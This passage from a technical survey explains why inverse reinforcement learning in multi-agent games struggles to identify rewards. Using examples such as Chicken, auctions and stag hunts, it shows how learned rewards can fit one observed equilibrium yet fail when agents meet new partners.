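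Another way to select a single reward is to fix its average. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this to predict how people with different preferences will react to a change, such as commuters when a train line closes. They assume that in each state, a particular weighted average of the rewards for the available actions has a known value, so only one reward fits each person. The accuracy of the predictions depends on this assumption being correct. If the average at every state in the road example were set to zero, with equal weights, driving on from the bridge or the tunnel would earn nothing and turning left would earn 0.9. A car trained on that reward would also keep turning left after the bridge closed.

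### Two environments instead of one

More data can sometimes replace such assumptions if it comes from a different environment or a demonstrator with a different discount factor. In the road example, the logarithm of the odds of turning left is

[R(left) − R(right)] + γ [R(bridge) − R(tunnel)]

For the first driver, with γ = 0.9, this expression equals 1.8. Suppose a second driver has the same reward but is less patient, with γ = 0.5. Under the true reward, the expression is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the second driver turns left 73% of the time. Under R′ it is still 1.8, so the second driver would turn left 86% of the time. Comparing the two drivers therefore separates the immediate reward from the later one.

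Cao and colleagues prove that two such demonstrators can identify the reward up to a constant, provided that their situations differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the proviso into a test that a computer can run. Both policies must come from the same R, so the formula for R must give the same answer for each:

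log π₁ + v₁ − γ₁T₁v₁ = log π₂ + v₂ − γ₂T₂v₂

There is one such equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the values of v₁ and v₂ in each state. Write Tᵢᵃ for the matrix of transition probabilities that demonstrator i faces when taking action a. Stacking the blocks

[ I − γ₁T₁ᵃ , I − γ₂T₂ᵃ ]

for all actions a gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, where |S| is the number of states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The missing 1 is the constant, which never affects behaviour in this setting.

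The two drivers at the fork do not meet the condition, because with four states the rank would have to be 7 and it is only 5. Their choices show that the bridge is worth 2 more than the tunnel, but not how much either is worth. Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where an agent can move in four directions from each square. They recovered the reward up to a constant both when they varied how often moves went astray and when they varied the discount factor.

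Some rewards cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. If a driver likes sunshine, no choice of route will reveal it, because driving does not affect the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any part of the state that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. They also show that a reward learned in two environments can still be used in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. In a grid with random wind, four demonstrators were enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind pattern, although the reward was still not identifiable.

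Knowing which features determine the reward also helps. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the rank was 552 but needed to be 799. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, they could recover it exactly. All these results require demonstrators who share one reward and choose as the model assumes. They also start from exact policies. When the equations are close to failing the rank test, small errors in estimating a policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

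### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators may also be consistently bad at part of a task. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the mistakes. They ask only for an upper limit εₖ on how much return each demonstrator k loses compared with the best policy. A reward is feasible if, for every k,

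(highest possible return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ

Suppose one driver always takes the tunnel and loses at most 2 compared with the better route. The bridge can then be better than the tunnel by at most 2. If another driver always takes the bridge and loses at most 0.5, the tunnel can be better by at most 0.5. The bridge's advantage must therefore lie between −0.5 and 2, which includes the true value of 1.8. Each new demonstrator can shrink this range but never widen it. A reward that is the same for all actions still satisfies every limit, so the algorithm chooses the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

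Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly best policy scored below the optimum under the learned reward. Increasing the number of demonstrators from 1 to 20 reduced this shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with maximum-entropy IRL. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. The model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with an average of 32% for maximum-entropy IRL.

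The method depends on the limits. If the engineer had set the tunnel driver's limit at 1 instead of 2, the algorithm would have ruled out the true reward. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

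## One observed equilibrium fits many different games

Several rewards can explain a single agent's behaviour. Inferring rewards from several agents has a further problem, because each agent at an equilibrium responds well to what the others actually do, but the data don't include how it would respond if they did something else.

Suppose the recordings from Chicken always show car A yielding and car B going. The table shows the true rewards again, A's first, with question marks replacing those that don't affect whether this outcome is an equilibrium.

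| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | ?, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes** | ?, ? | −10, ? |

A would do worse by going (−10 instead of −1), and B would do worse by yielding (0 instead of +1). The equilibrium requires nothing else, so the four question marks, including B's penalty for a crash, could be any numbers.

### The feasible reward set in a game

Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set of a Markov game as all combinations of reward functions, one per agent, under which the observed joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the observed policies are deterministic, and write aᴱ₋ᵢ for what the others do in state s. Agent i's rewards against that play must then have the form

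Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, aᴱ₋ᵢ) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aᴱ₋ᵢ) V(s′) − A(s, aᵢ)

V can be any function of the state. A(s, aᵢ) is what agent i would lose by choosing aᵢ, so it is zero for the demonstrated action and zero or more for the rest. This much is the single-agent ambiguity again. But whenever another agent departs from its observed action, Rᵢ can take any value at all. With two agents and five actions each, agent i has 25 rewards per state, and 20 of them are free. (The formula as Freihaut and Ramponi print it fixes these 20 as well, which conflicts with their own examples.)

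Rewards of zero everywhere always belong to the set here too, as *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) points out.

Judging a member of the set is also harder with several agents than with one. All of a single agent's optimal policies earn the same return, so an engineer can measure how far a trained policy falls short of it. A game has no such benchmark because the same agent can earn different returns in different equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use the Nash gap instead.

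### Estimating the set from recordings

Some researchers try to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the observed behavior and leave the choice of one for later. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes this approach for one agent. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) does the same for two players who repeat a one-shot game with the same strategies each time.

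Even the few constraints an equilibrium does impose can be hard to establish. If car A never goes when B goes, then going may be equally good for A or much worse, so the crash penalty could be any size. If A goes even one time in a million in that situation, going must be exactly as good as not going, because at an exact equilibrium A would otherwise always take the better action. That rules out any crash penalty, yet the recordings will look the same in both cases. Barbara and colleagues prove that, for exact equilibria, no fixed number of recordings is enough to estimate the set of rewards consistent with the equilibrium in every game.

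The problem becomes manageable if each action that a player uses at all has a probability of at least p. The number of recordings needed is then roughly proportional to

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − p)) + (m + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where m is the number of actions per player, ε is the permitted error in the set, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The first term is the cost of finding out which actions the players use. For p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it comes to about 3,000 recordings.

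Another option is to assume only that players get within α of their best payoff. An action with a probability far below α then hardly affects the set. But for small ε, the number of recordings needed grows as 1/α, so halving α doubles the number needed. More recordings also make the estimate of the set more accurate without making the set itself smaller.

### One single-agent problem per player

Fu and colleagues' method, IESAR, first estimates every agent's policy from the recordings. Then, for each agent, it holds the others at their estimated policies and runs ordinary single-agent IRL in the resulting decision process. It never has to compute an equilibrium, and the number of equilibria in the true game does not matter.

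The single-agent method must ensure that any policy optimal under the learned reward earns nearly the same return as the demonstrator, whichever reward in the permitted class is the true one. This excludes the zero reward. Fu and colleagues prove that, when this condition holds, the demonstrated policies are close to an equilibrium under the learned rewards in any Markov game.

For one-shot games, they also prove that policies trained on the learned rewards, each against the demonstrated play of the others, are close to an equilibrium under the true rewards, with an error that grows with the number of players. The proof relies on *strong rationality*, which also appears in *Computational Rationalization* (2013). This criterion requires that, under every permitted reward, the trained policies' Nash gap exceed the demonstrators' by at most a small amount. The proof does not extend to games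 in which agents affect each other's transitions, which include most multi-step games.

Fu and colleagues nevertheless tested one such game, Keep-Away, in which an agent tries to reach a landmark while an adversary tries to push it away. Policies trained with IESAR had a Nash gap of 0.067 under the true rewards, compared with 0.011 for the demonstrators and 41.3 for random policies. Policies trained to copy the demonstrators directly had a gap of 0.032. Fu and colleagues regard the trained methods as roughly equivalent, although the agent trained with IESAR earned −6.50 on average and the demonstrator −3.84. A policy can have a small Nash gap and still earn a lower return. The gaps are also estimates, since they depend on how well further training can find a better policy.

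### The learned game of Chicken

Fu and colleagues then ran IESAR on Chicken, with car A yielding and car B going as the only demonstration. They required each car's reward to ignore what the other car does and limited its size. The method returned these rewards:

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0.255, −0.233 | 0.255, 0.267 |
| **A goes** | −0.245, −0.233 | −0.245, 0.267 |

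Yielding is now better for A by 0.5 whatever B does, and going is better for B by 0.5 whatever A does. The demonstrated outcome is therefore the only equilibrium left, and the equilibria in which A goes and B yields, or in which both randomise, have disappeared. Fu and colleagues call the result a cooperative game because the players no longer conflict over who crosses first.

The learned rewards also fail to show how much each player has at stake. Under the true rewards, A would lose 9 by changing its action at the demonstrated outcome, and B would lose only 1. Under the learned rewards, each would lose 0.5, the largest difference the size limit allows.

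None of this matters while the two cars meet only each other, because A yields, B goes, and the Nash gap under the true rewards is zero. But a car trained on B's learned reward will go no matter which driver it meets. If the other driver also goes, it earns −10 instead of the −1 it would have earned by yielding. Against a driver who goes with probability q, going earns 1 − 11q on average and yielding earns −q. When q is above 0.1, always going earns 10q − 1 less than yielding. At q = 0.5, the loss is 4 per encounter.

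If a company installed B's learned reward in its whole fleet, any two cars that met at an intersection would crash. With A's learned reward, both would yield, earn 0 and never cross.

For one driver, a new partner is a change in the environment, much like the closing of the bridge, so the same failure can occur outside games. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a single-agent reward can fail to transfer when only the discount factor changes. But in Chicken, a different person in the other car is enough to cause the failure, even if the intersection and the rules stay the same.

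### Bidders who meet new rivals

Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *player-agnostic rationality*. A learned reward Rᵢ meets it if, for every possible policy π₋ᵢ of the others,

| maxπᵢ Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − maxπᵢ Rᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) | < ε

where Rᵢ* is the true reward and each maximum is the best return agent i can get against π₋ᵢ. Car B's learned reward puts this best return at 0.267 whatever A does. The true figures are +1 if A yields and −1 if A goes, so the learned reward is off by 0.73 in one case and 1.27 in the other.

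The standard is weak because it compares only the best returns, not the actions that earn them. A learned reward that swapped "yield" and "go" in B's true rewards would pass with zero error, yet a car trained on it would do the opposite of what it should. A more direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward against each new partner and measure its loss under the true reward. For car B, that loss is as high as 9.

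One way to meet the standard is to allow only rewards that the demonstrations can identify. Auctions are a convenient case. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so a bidder who values the item at v and bids b gains v − b if they win. Let G(b) be the chance that a bid of b wins against the observed rivals. The best bid maximises (v − b)G(b), which means that

v = b + G(b) / G′(b)

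Suppose a single rival's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then G(b) = b and v = 2b, so a bidder who offers 0.4 must value the item at 0.8. If a new rival never bids above 0.3, copying the old offer of 0.4 always wins and gains 0.4. A bidder who knows the item is worth 0.8 to them can work out that an offer just above 0.3 also always wins, and gains almost 0.5.

Fu and colleagues tested this in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders. They softened the rules so that a higher bid made winning more likely but not certain. The bidders' average valuations were 1.0, 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0. After learning the first bidder's reward, the researchers lowered the average valuations of the other three by 1 and let all four bidders settle into a new equilibrium. The table gives the first bidder's average payoff.

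| First bidder's strategy | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, using the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Cloning, which repeats the original strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Learned reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Learned reward, one valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, so many different rewards fitted the demonstrations. It earned 87% of the oracle's payoff against the original rivals and 79% against the new ones. The model with one unknown, the bidder's average valuation, earned 98% and 99%. The results for cloning and the neural network varied too much between runs to rank the two reliably, but both clearly earned less than the one-unknown model.

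Fu and colleagues built the bidders, so they knew that a single valuation was enough because each bidder cared only about the item's value and its price. A real application might lack that knowledge, and a real bidder might also want to make a competitor pay more. A model with one valuation could represent that motive only as a higher value for the item, so it would predict the wrong bids against other opponents.

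### Equilibria that exist only in the learned game

In Chicken, the learned rewards had too few equilibria. Other feasible rewards have too many, and then even agents trained together can go wrong.

Recall the two cooks who are each rewarded for their own deliveries. Cooking is always better for each of them, so the recordings show both cooking. The following rewards fit those recordings:

| | B cooks | B passes |
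|---|---|---|
| **A cooks** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **A passes** | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

When the other cook is cooking, each prefers to cook by a margin of 10, as in the true game. But it is now also an equilibrium for both to pass ingredients, and a more attractive one. Two robots trained on these rewards could settle on it and deliver no soup, even though under the true rewards either could gain 30 by starting to cook.

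With one agent, if a learned reward makes the demonstrated action strictly better than every alternative in every state, the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one, and successful training in the same environment must produce it. In a game, the same margin only rules out changes by one agent at a time, so both cooks could still change together.

An earlier version of the paper by Freihaut and Ramponi gives a similar example with a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Suppose the recordings show only the stag equilibrium. One feasible set of rewards gives each hunter 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if only one does and −1 if neither does. Hunting stag is then always better, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Another feasible set also gives each hunter 2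 if both hunt stag. If only one does, that hunter gets −1 and the other gets 2, and if neither does, each gets −10. This game resembles Chicken, and it is now an equilibrium for one to hunt stag and the other hare.

### How large the loss can be

When the consequences last, such mistakes can be about as costly as the size of the rewards allows. Freihaut and Ramponi prove this with a game that one can picture as two vans choosing a depot, north or south. If they choose the same depot, they work together from then on and each earns 1 per step. If they choose different depots, they earn nothing from then on. The first step also has its own rewards, with van A's first:

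| | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| **A north** | 3, 2, then 1 per step | 0, 0, then 0 |
| **A south** | 0, 0, then 0 | 2, 3, then 1 per step |

The vans agree that they should meet and disagree about where. Both choosing north is an equilibrium, as is both choosing south. Suppose the recordings show both choosing north, and that an algorithm knows this policy and the transitions exactly. It may still return the following rewards:

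| | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| **A north** | 2, 2, then 1 per step | −1, 2, then 1 per step |
| **A south** | 2, −1, then 1 per step | −2, −2, then −1 per step |

Both choosing north is still an equilibrium, but now A choosing north and B choosing south is one too. A would do worse by joining B in the south, and B would do equally well in the north, so neither has a reason to move. A choosing south and B choosing north is an equilibrium for the same reason.

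In the true game, vans that separate earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, later rewards of 1 per step are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A van that switched to join the other would gain 11 or 12 in total, depending on the depot. With γ = 0.99, it would gain 101 or 102. The Nash gap therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). No gap can grow faster, because any policy's return is at most the largest reward times 1/(1 − γ).

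Freihaut and Ramponi state the result for any algorithm that returns a feasible reward other than a constant, but their proof presents only one harmful feasible reward. It establishes that a reward can fit perfect data and still be this bad, but does not show that every algorithm would choose such a reward. Their example also depends on ties, since B is indifferent between the depots when A is in the north. The cooks' game does not need ties. If the cooks faced the same choice at every step, both passing would have a Nash gap of 30/(1 − γ), or 300 at γ = 0.9.

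Freihaut and Ramponi tested how often the problem arises in the same game, which they label a stag hunt. They gave an IRL algorithm one equilibrium, computed all the equilibria under the reward it returned, picked one at random and measured its Nash gap under the true rewards. Across 10,000 repetitions, the learned rewards produced new equilibria, and the average gap was above zero. These averages depend on how the algorithm chooses among feasible rewards, so one should not expect the same averages elsewhere.

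To keep agents from reaching a different equilibrium, an algorithm can choose a reward under which the demonstrated equilibrium is the only one. Freihaut and Ramponi suggest this as a goal for future methods, and the rewards IESAR found for Chicken already meet it. But those rewards also make car B crash when it meets a stranger. Chicken has three equilibria, and a reward that leaves only one of them omits the incentives that produce the other two. Removing extra equilibria helps agents that are trained together and only meet each other.

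A single equilibrium can be enough to learn a useful reward in simple cases. Freihaut and Ramponi also trained two agents to reach separate goals on a nine-square grid, and chose the feasible reward that favoured the demonstrated policies by the widest margin. They then changed the grid, first by making some moves fail half the time and later by adding an obstacle. With enough data, agents retrained on the learned rewards had smaller Nash gaps in the changed grids than agents that copied the demonstrations. With the obstacle, one of the copying agents never reached its goal.

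### Observing every equilibrium

An obvious way to rule out more rewards is to observe every equilibrium instead of just one. Freihaut and Ramponi propose a smaller feasible set that contains only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium.

In Chicken this works well. Let g be what car A gains by going when B yields, and l what A loses by going when B goes. The two equilibria in which one car goes and the other yields require only that neither g nor l be negative. In the third, B goes 10% of the time and A is indifferent, so

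0.9g = 0.1l

which gives l = 9g. In the true game, g is 1 and l is 9. The data do not show the size of g, but as long as it is above zero, a car trained on such a reward goes when its partner goes less than 10% of the time and yields when the partner goes more often. That is the right response to any partner. Without the third equilibrium, the threshold could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

Two games can share all their equilibria even if one is not a rescaled version of the other. A theorem in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) does not rule this out, because it concerns rules that must work for every game. Tewolde considers rules that transform each player's payoff in each outcome separately, and proves that the only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game are positive affine, meaning that they rescale payoffs by a positive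 factor and shift them.

In the cooks' game, for example, both cooking is the only equilibrium, so observing it reveals every equilibrium. The harmful rewards with 20 for both passing remain in the smaller set because the definition requires the true equilibria to remain equilibria but allows new ones. Even if an engineer also forbids new ones, the learned rewards could still make B always cook and make A copy B. Both cooking would then be the only equilibrium, but if A's partner passed ingredients, A would pass them back and lose 30.

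In practice, groups tend to settle on one equilibrium and stay there. Everyone in Britain drives on the left, so British traffic data can't show that driving on the right would work just as well. Checking that the list of equilibria is complete would require computing the equilibria of a game whose rewards are unknown. Even with known rewards, finding a single equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is computationally intractable, as Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge.

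Knowledge about the structure of the game can also narrow the feasible set. Barbara and colleagues mention symmetry as a constraint that an engineer could add. If the two drivers in Chicken are interchangeable, then A, like B, prefers to go when the other yields, and B, like A, prefers to yield when the other goes. One recorded outcome is then enough to recover the second equilibrium, and B's crash penalty is no longer unconstrained. Only the 10% threshold remains unknown. Symmetry would be a poor assumption for a lorry and a bicycle.

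Data on the same agent with other partners can also supply the missing comparisons, as Fu and colleagues suggest. A single recording of B meeting a driver who goes would show whether B yields. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes collecting such data by observing an agent in different groups. In the corresponding single-agent case, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that observing two experts in sufficiently different environments can make a reward transferable. Noisy demonstrators help similarly because they occasionally try actions that an exact equilibrium would never include.

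## What noisy or varied play reveals about the rewards

As with the driver at the fork, a demonstrator who sometimes takes a worse action shows how much worse it is. Write λ = 1/β for the noise level, as Freihaut and Ramponi do. If an agent takes the better of two actions with probability p, that action is better by

λ log(p / (1 − p))

Moderately noisy play is best for estimating how much more one action is worth than another. Suppose the better of an agent's two actions is worth 1 more than the other, and an engineer who knows the noise level λ has 1,000 recordings of the agent choosing between them. At λ = 0.1 the agent errs about once in 22,000 choices, so the recordings probably contain no mistakes and show only which action is better. At λ = 10 the agent chooses almost at random, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.63. The estimate is most precise when the agent takes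 the better action about 92% of the time, which gives a standard error of 0.05.

In a game, however, "better" means better on average against what the other agents were doing at the time.

### The averaged reward

Take two agents, A and B, with policies μ and ν, at a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Agent A's policy is

μ(a | s) = exp((Q̄(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q̄(s, a′) / λ)

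Taking logarithms gives Q̄(s, a) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s). But Q̄ is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, both averaged over B's actions:

Q̄(s, a) = R̄(s, a) + γ Σ T̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Setting the two expressions equal gives the equation that Freihaut and Ramponi use to describe the feasible rewards:

Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b) = λ log μ(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T̄(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

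The left side is R̄(s, a), A's reward averaged over B's play. The right side is Cao and colleagues' single-agent formula applied to A's induced decision process.

In Chicken with λ = 1, each driver goes about 22% of the time at one QRE. As before, let g be what car A gains by going when B yields, and l what A loses by going when B goes. The equation becomes

0.776g − 0.224l = log(0.224 / 0.776) = −1.24

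The true values, g = 1 and l = 9, satisfy this equation, but so do many others:

| g | l | What a car trained on these rewards does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Goes if its partner goes less than 10% of the time |
| −1 | 2.1 | Always yields |
| −3 | −4.8 | Goes if its partner goes more than 38% of the time |

The third car yields to drivers who yield and crashes into drivers who go.

### Counting the unknowns

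Let |S| be the number of states, and |A| and |B| the numbers of actions available to agents A and B. Agent A's reward function has |S||A||B| entries, one for each state and pair of actions. A's policy gives only |S||A| equations, which also contain |S| unknown values of V. B's policy does not help, because in a general-sum game it depends on B's own rewards.

If both players have five actions, A has 25 rewards per state. A deterministic equilibrium leaves 20 of them free and constrains the other five only through inequalities. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) replaces those inequalities with five equations. Because V is unknown, the equations remove only four degrees of freedom per state, leaving 21.

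Freihaut and Ramponi describe the remaining freedom by solving for one reward at a time:

R(s, a, b) = [ R̄(s, a) − Σ ν(b′ | s) R(s, a, b′) ] / ν(b | s)

The sum runs over B's other actions b′. An algorithm can give R any values for those actions, and the formula then sets R for action b so that the average is correct. They conclude that, without further assumptions, behaviour can identify at most the averaged reward in a general-sum game, and that average is still subject to the single-agent ambiguity in V.

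An average is enough to predict A's choices against the same opponent in the same environment, but not how A would respond to an opponent who mixed the same actions in different proportions.

### Noisy and exact observations compared

In the depot-game experiment from the previous section, the IRL algorithm observed an exact Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi ran the experiment another 10,000 times with a QRE instead, which they computed by repeatedly updating each player's policy against the other's until neither changed.

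The rewards learned from exact equilibria often created new equilibria in which neither agent randomises, while those learned from a QRE created none. The QRE rewards also matched the true rewards more closely on Pearson correlation, which measures how close two sets of numbers come to a straight-line relationship, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their rankings. A perfect match scores 1 on both measures, which *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses. Freihaut and Ramponi call both correlations significantly higher for the QRE, but they show them only in a bar chart whose scale goes up to about 0.6.

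These results depend on which feasible reward the algorithm picks. The third row of the table above corresponds to the following game, in which yielding always earns 0:

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **A goes** | −3, 0 | 4.8, 4.8 |

The learned rewards fit the noisy recordings from Chicken as well as the true rewards do. But under the learned rewards, the two original equilibria, in which one car goes and the other yields, have disappeared, and both cars going is now an equilibrium. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between A's learned and true rewards are both −0.95. Noise rules out many bad rewards, but an algorithm without a good rule for choosing among the rest can still return rewards that make cars crash.

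### Actions the opponent rarely takes

The formula for R(s, a, b) divides by ν(b | s), so it is unreliable for actions that B rarely takes. Freihaut and Ramponi bound the error. For any reward R that fits the exact policies, they show that some reward R̂ fits the estimated ones and satisfies

|R(s, a, b) − R̂(s, a, b)| ≤ [ λ |log μ(a | s) − log μ̂(a | s)| + γE + Rmax Σ |ν(b′ | s) − ν̂(b′ | s)| ] / [ ν(b | s) ν̂(b | s) ]

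Hats mark estimates, and Rmax is the largest possible reward. E is the largest error, over B's actions, in the expected value of the next state. The three terms in the numerator are therefore errors in A's policy, in the transitions and in B's policy. (The proof in the appendix doubles the right side.)

If B takes an action 1% of the time and the estimate is also 1%, the denominator is 0.01 × 0.01, so the bound multiplies the errors by 10,000. This is pessimistic, because the formula for R divides an error in the averaged reward by ν(b | s) only once, which multiplies it by 100.

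Suppose car A meets drivers who go 1% of the time. With λ = 1, A goes 71% of the time. From 10,000 recordings, an engineer can estimate A's log odds of going with a standard error of 0.022. Even if the engineer knows g and the 1% figure exactly, the standard error in l is 100 times as large, or 2.2, compared with a true value of 9. This is a problem because a wrong reward often does the most harm in the rarest events, such as crashes.

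If the engineer misjudges how often B goes, the estimate of where A will end up is wrong too, even when the game's transitions are known exactly. The bound also omits this effect, though Freihaut and Ramponi include it in a later bound on the induced transitions. Their analysis of how many recordings an algorithm needs assumes a minimum probability for every action, and the number needed grows steeply as the rarest action becomes rarer.

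### A noisy game can have several equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to noisy play partly because, they say, it gives a game a unique equilibrium. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* makes the same claim for general-sum games. If this were always true, an engineer would not need to ask which equilibrium the demonstrators had reached, or which one newly trained agents would reach.

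A small coordination game is a counterexample. Two drivers on a narrow road each choose left or right, and each earns 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If one driver picks left with probability p, the other earns p by picking left and 1 − p by picking right. The difference is 2p − 1, so at a QRE in which both have the same policy,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1) / λ))

One solution is always p = 0.5. Near that point, the right side of the equation changes 1/(2λ) times as fast as p. When λ is below 0.5, this rate is greater than 1, so the equation has two other solutions. At λ = 0.25, the solutions are 0.5, 0.979 and 0.021. The same rewards and noise can therefore lead drivers to keep mostly left, keep mostly right or choose at random.

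Chicken also has three QREs at λ = 1. In one, each driver goes 22% of the time. In another, A goes 73% of the time and B only 0.2%, and in the third these rates are reversed.

Freihaut and Ramponi support the claim of uniqueness by citing work by Leonardos and colleagues on multi-agent *competition*. The claim does hold in two-player zero-sum games. Each player's noise adds a term that rewards randomness, which makes the objective strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's, so there is exactly one equilibrium. Enough noise also leaves a single equilibrium in any one-shot game, because each player then responds only weakly to the others. The coordination game has only one QRE when λ is at least 0.5. But at λ = 0.5, a driver whose partner always keeps left still keeps right 12% of the time, which is a high error rate for driving.

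The equation for the averaged reward holds at every QRE, so the QRE does not need to be unique. If there are several, however, an engineer cannot predict behaviour from the reward alone. Agents trained on the true rewards of the coordination game might keep right although the demonstrators kept left, and would then collide with them.

### Watching an agent with different opponents

Several equilibria can be an advantage to an engineer who observes more than one. Suppose one town has settled on the QRE in which A and B both go 22% of the time, and another on the one in which A goes 73% of the time and B goes 0.2%. If A has the same rewards in both towns, the recordings give two equations:

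0.776g − 0.224l = −1.24

0.998g − 0.002l = 0.98

The only solution is g = 1 and l = 9, up to rounding. A car trained on these rewards responds correctly to any partner.

In a one-shot game, each opponent gives one equation with |B| unknowns for every pair of A's actions. An engineer therefore needs |B| opponents whose policies are linearly independent, and those policies should differ clearly. If drivers go 22% of the time in one town and 20% in the other, an error of 0.01 in A's log odds can change the inferred l by about 0.4.

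Symmetry can take the place of a second opponent. In an earlier version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stag hunt whose two players have the same rewards but different amounts of noise. Player 1 hunts stag 78% of the time and player 2 hunts stag 89% of the time. Let x be the gain from choosing stag when the other hunts stag, and y the loss from choosing stag when the other hunts hare. The two players' choices give

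0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58

0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

so x is about 3 and y about 1, which are the true values. (The calculation works if player 1 has β = 0.5 and player 2 has β = 1. Freihaut and Ramponi give these numbers as values of λ.) If both players had the same noise and the same policy, the two equations would be identical and x and y would remain unknown.

Some features of A's rewards stay hidden however many opponents A meets. In Chicken, A earns 0 if both yield and −1 if only A yields, but A's choices don't reveal this difference because A cannot influence what B does. Potential shaping in multi-step games also stays hidden, but as with the closed bridge, it can still cause problems when the environment changes.

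### A new opponent as a new environment

Rolland and colleagues' rank test shows whether two environments are enough to identify a single agent's reward up to a constant. Freihaut and Ramponi apply the same test to games, with two opponents in place of two environments. They build the same stacked matrix from A's induced transitions and discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂, against the two opponents. A's averaged reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. This can be much more convenient than the single-agent version, because an engineer can record the same driver in light and heavy traffic more easily than rebuild a junction.

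The theorem requires A's averaged reward to be the same against both opponents, which is a demanding condition. Chicken doesn't meet it, because going earns 1 − 11q on average when the other driver goes with probability q, and this average changes whenever q changes.

The condition holds if the other agents affect only which states A reaches, and A's reward depends only on the state and its own action. The junction of Haynam and colleagues can be described this way if the state records whether a car has arrived or collided. Other drivers then change A's chance of reaching those states, but not the reward A gets in them. The averaged reward is then A's actual reward, so passing the test identifies the whole reward function up to a constant.

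In practice the engineer has only estimates of the transitions, and a matrix built from estimates could pass the test by accident. Freihaut and Ramponi carry over a safeguard from Rolland and colleagues. If each row of the estimated transition matrices has a total error of at most ε, the true matrix also passes provided that the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one exceeds

ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂)

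(The smallest one is zero because the constant cannot be inferred from behaviour.) With five actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.14.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* obtains a similar rank condition by placing an agent in two different groups. If the condition holds and the agent cares only about its own reward, that reward is identifiable up to a constant. If the agent also cares about the rewards of others, observing it in two groups can leave an unknown shift in each state. To remove these shifts, the engineer has to observe the other agents in two groups as well.

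### Rewards that separate

Another way to reduce the number of unknowns is to assume that the reward is *linearly separable*, meaning that it is the sum of one part for each agent's action:

R(s, a, b) = U(s, a) + W(s, b)

With five actions each, and with W set to zero for one of B's actions, this leaves nine unknowns per state instead of 25.

Some versions of the prisoner's dilemma have this form. Suppose each player can help the other, which lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The helper loses the same amount whatever the other player does, so a single QRE is enough to infer that loss. With λ = 1, if a player helps 27% of the time, the inferred loss is log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. The gain of 3 cannot be inferred, because neither player can affect whether the other helps.

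Separability is a poor assumption for most strategic situations. In a one-shot game, it means B's action never changes which of A's actions is best. In Chicken, going gives A a payoff 1 higher than yielding if B yields, but 9 lower if B goes, so no separable reward can describe the game.

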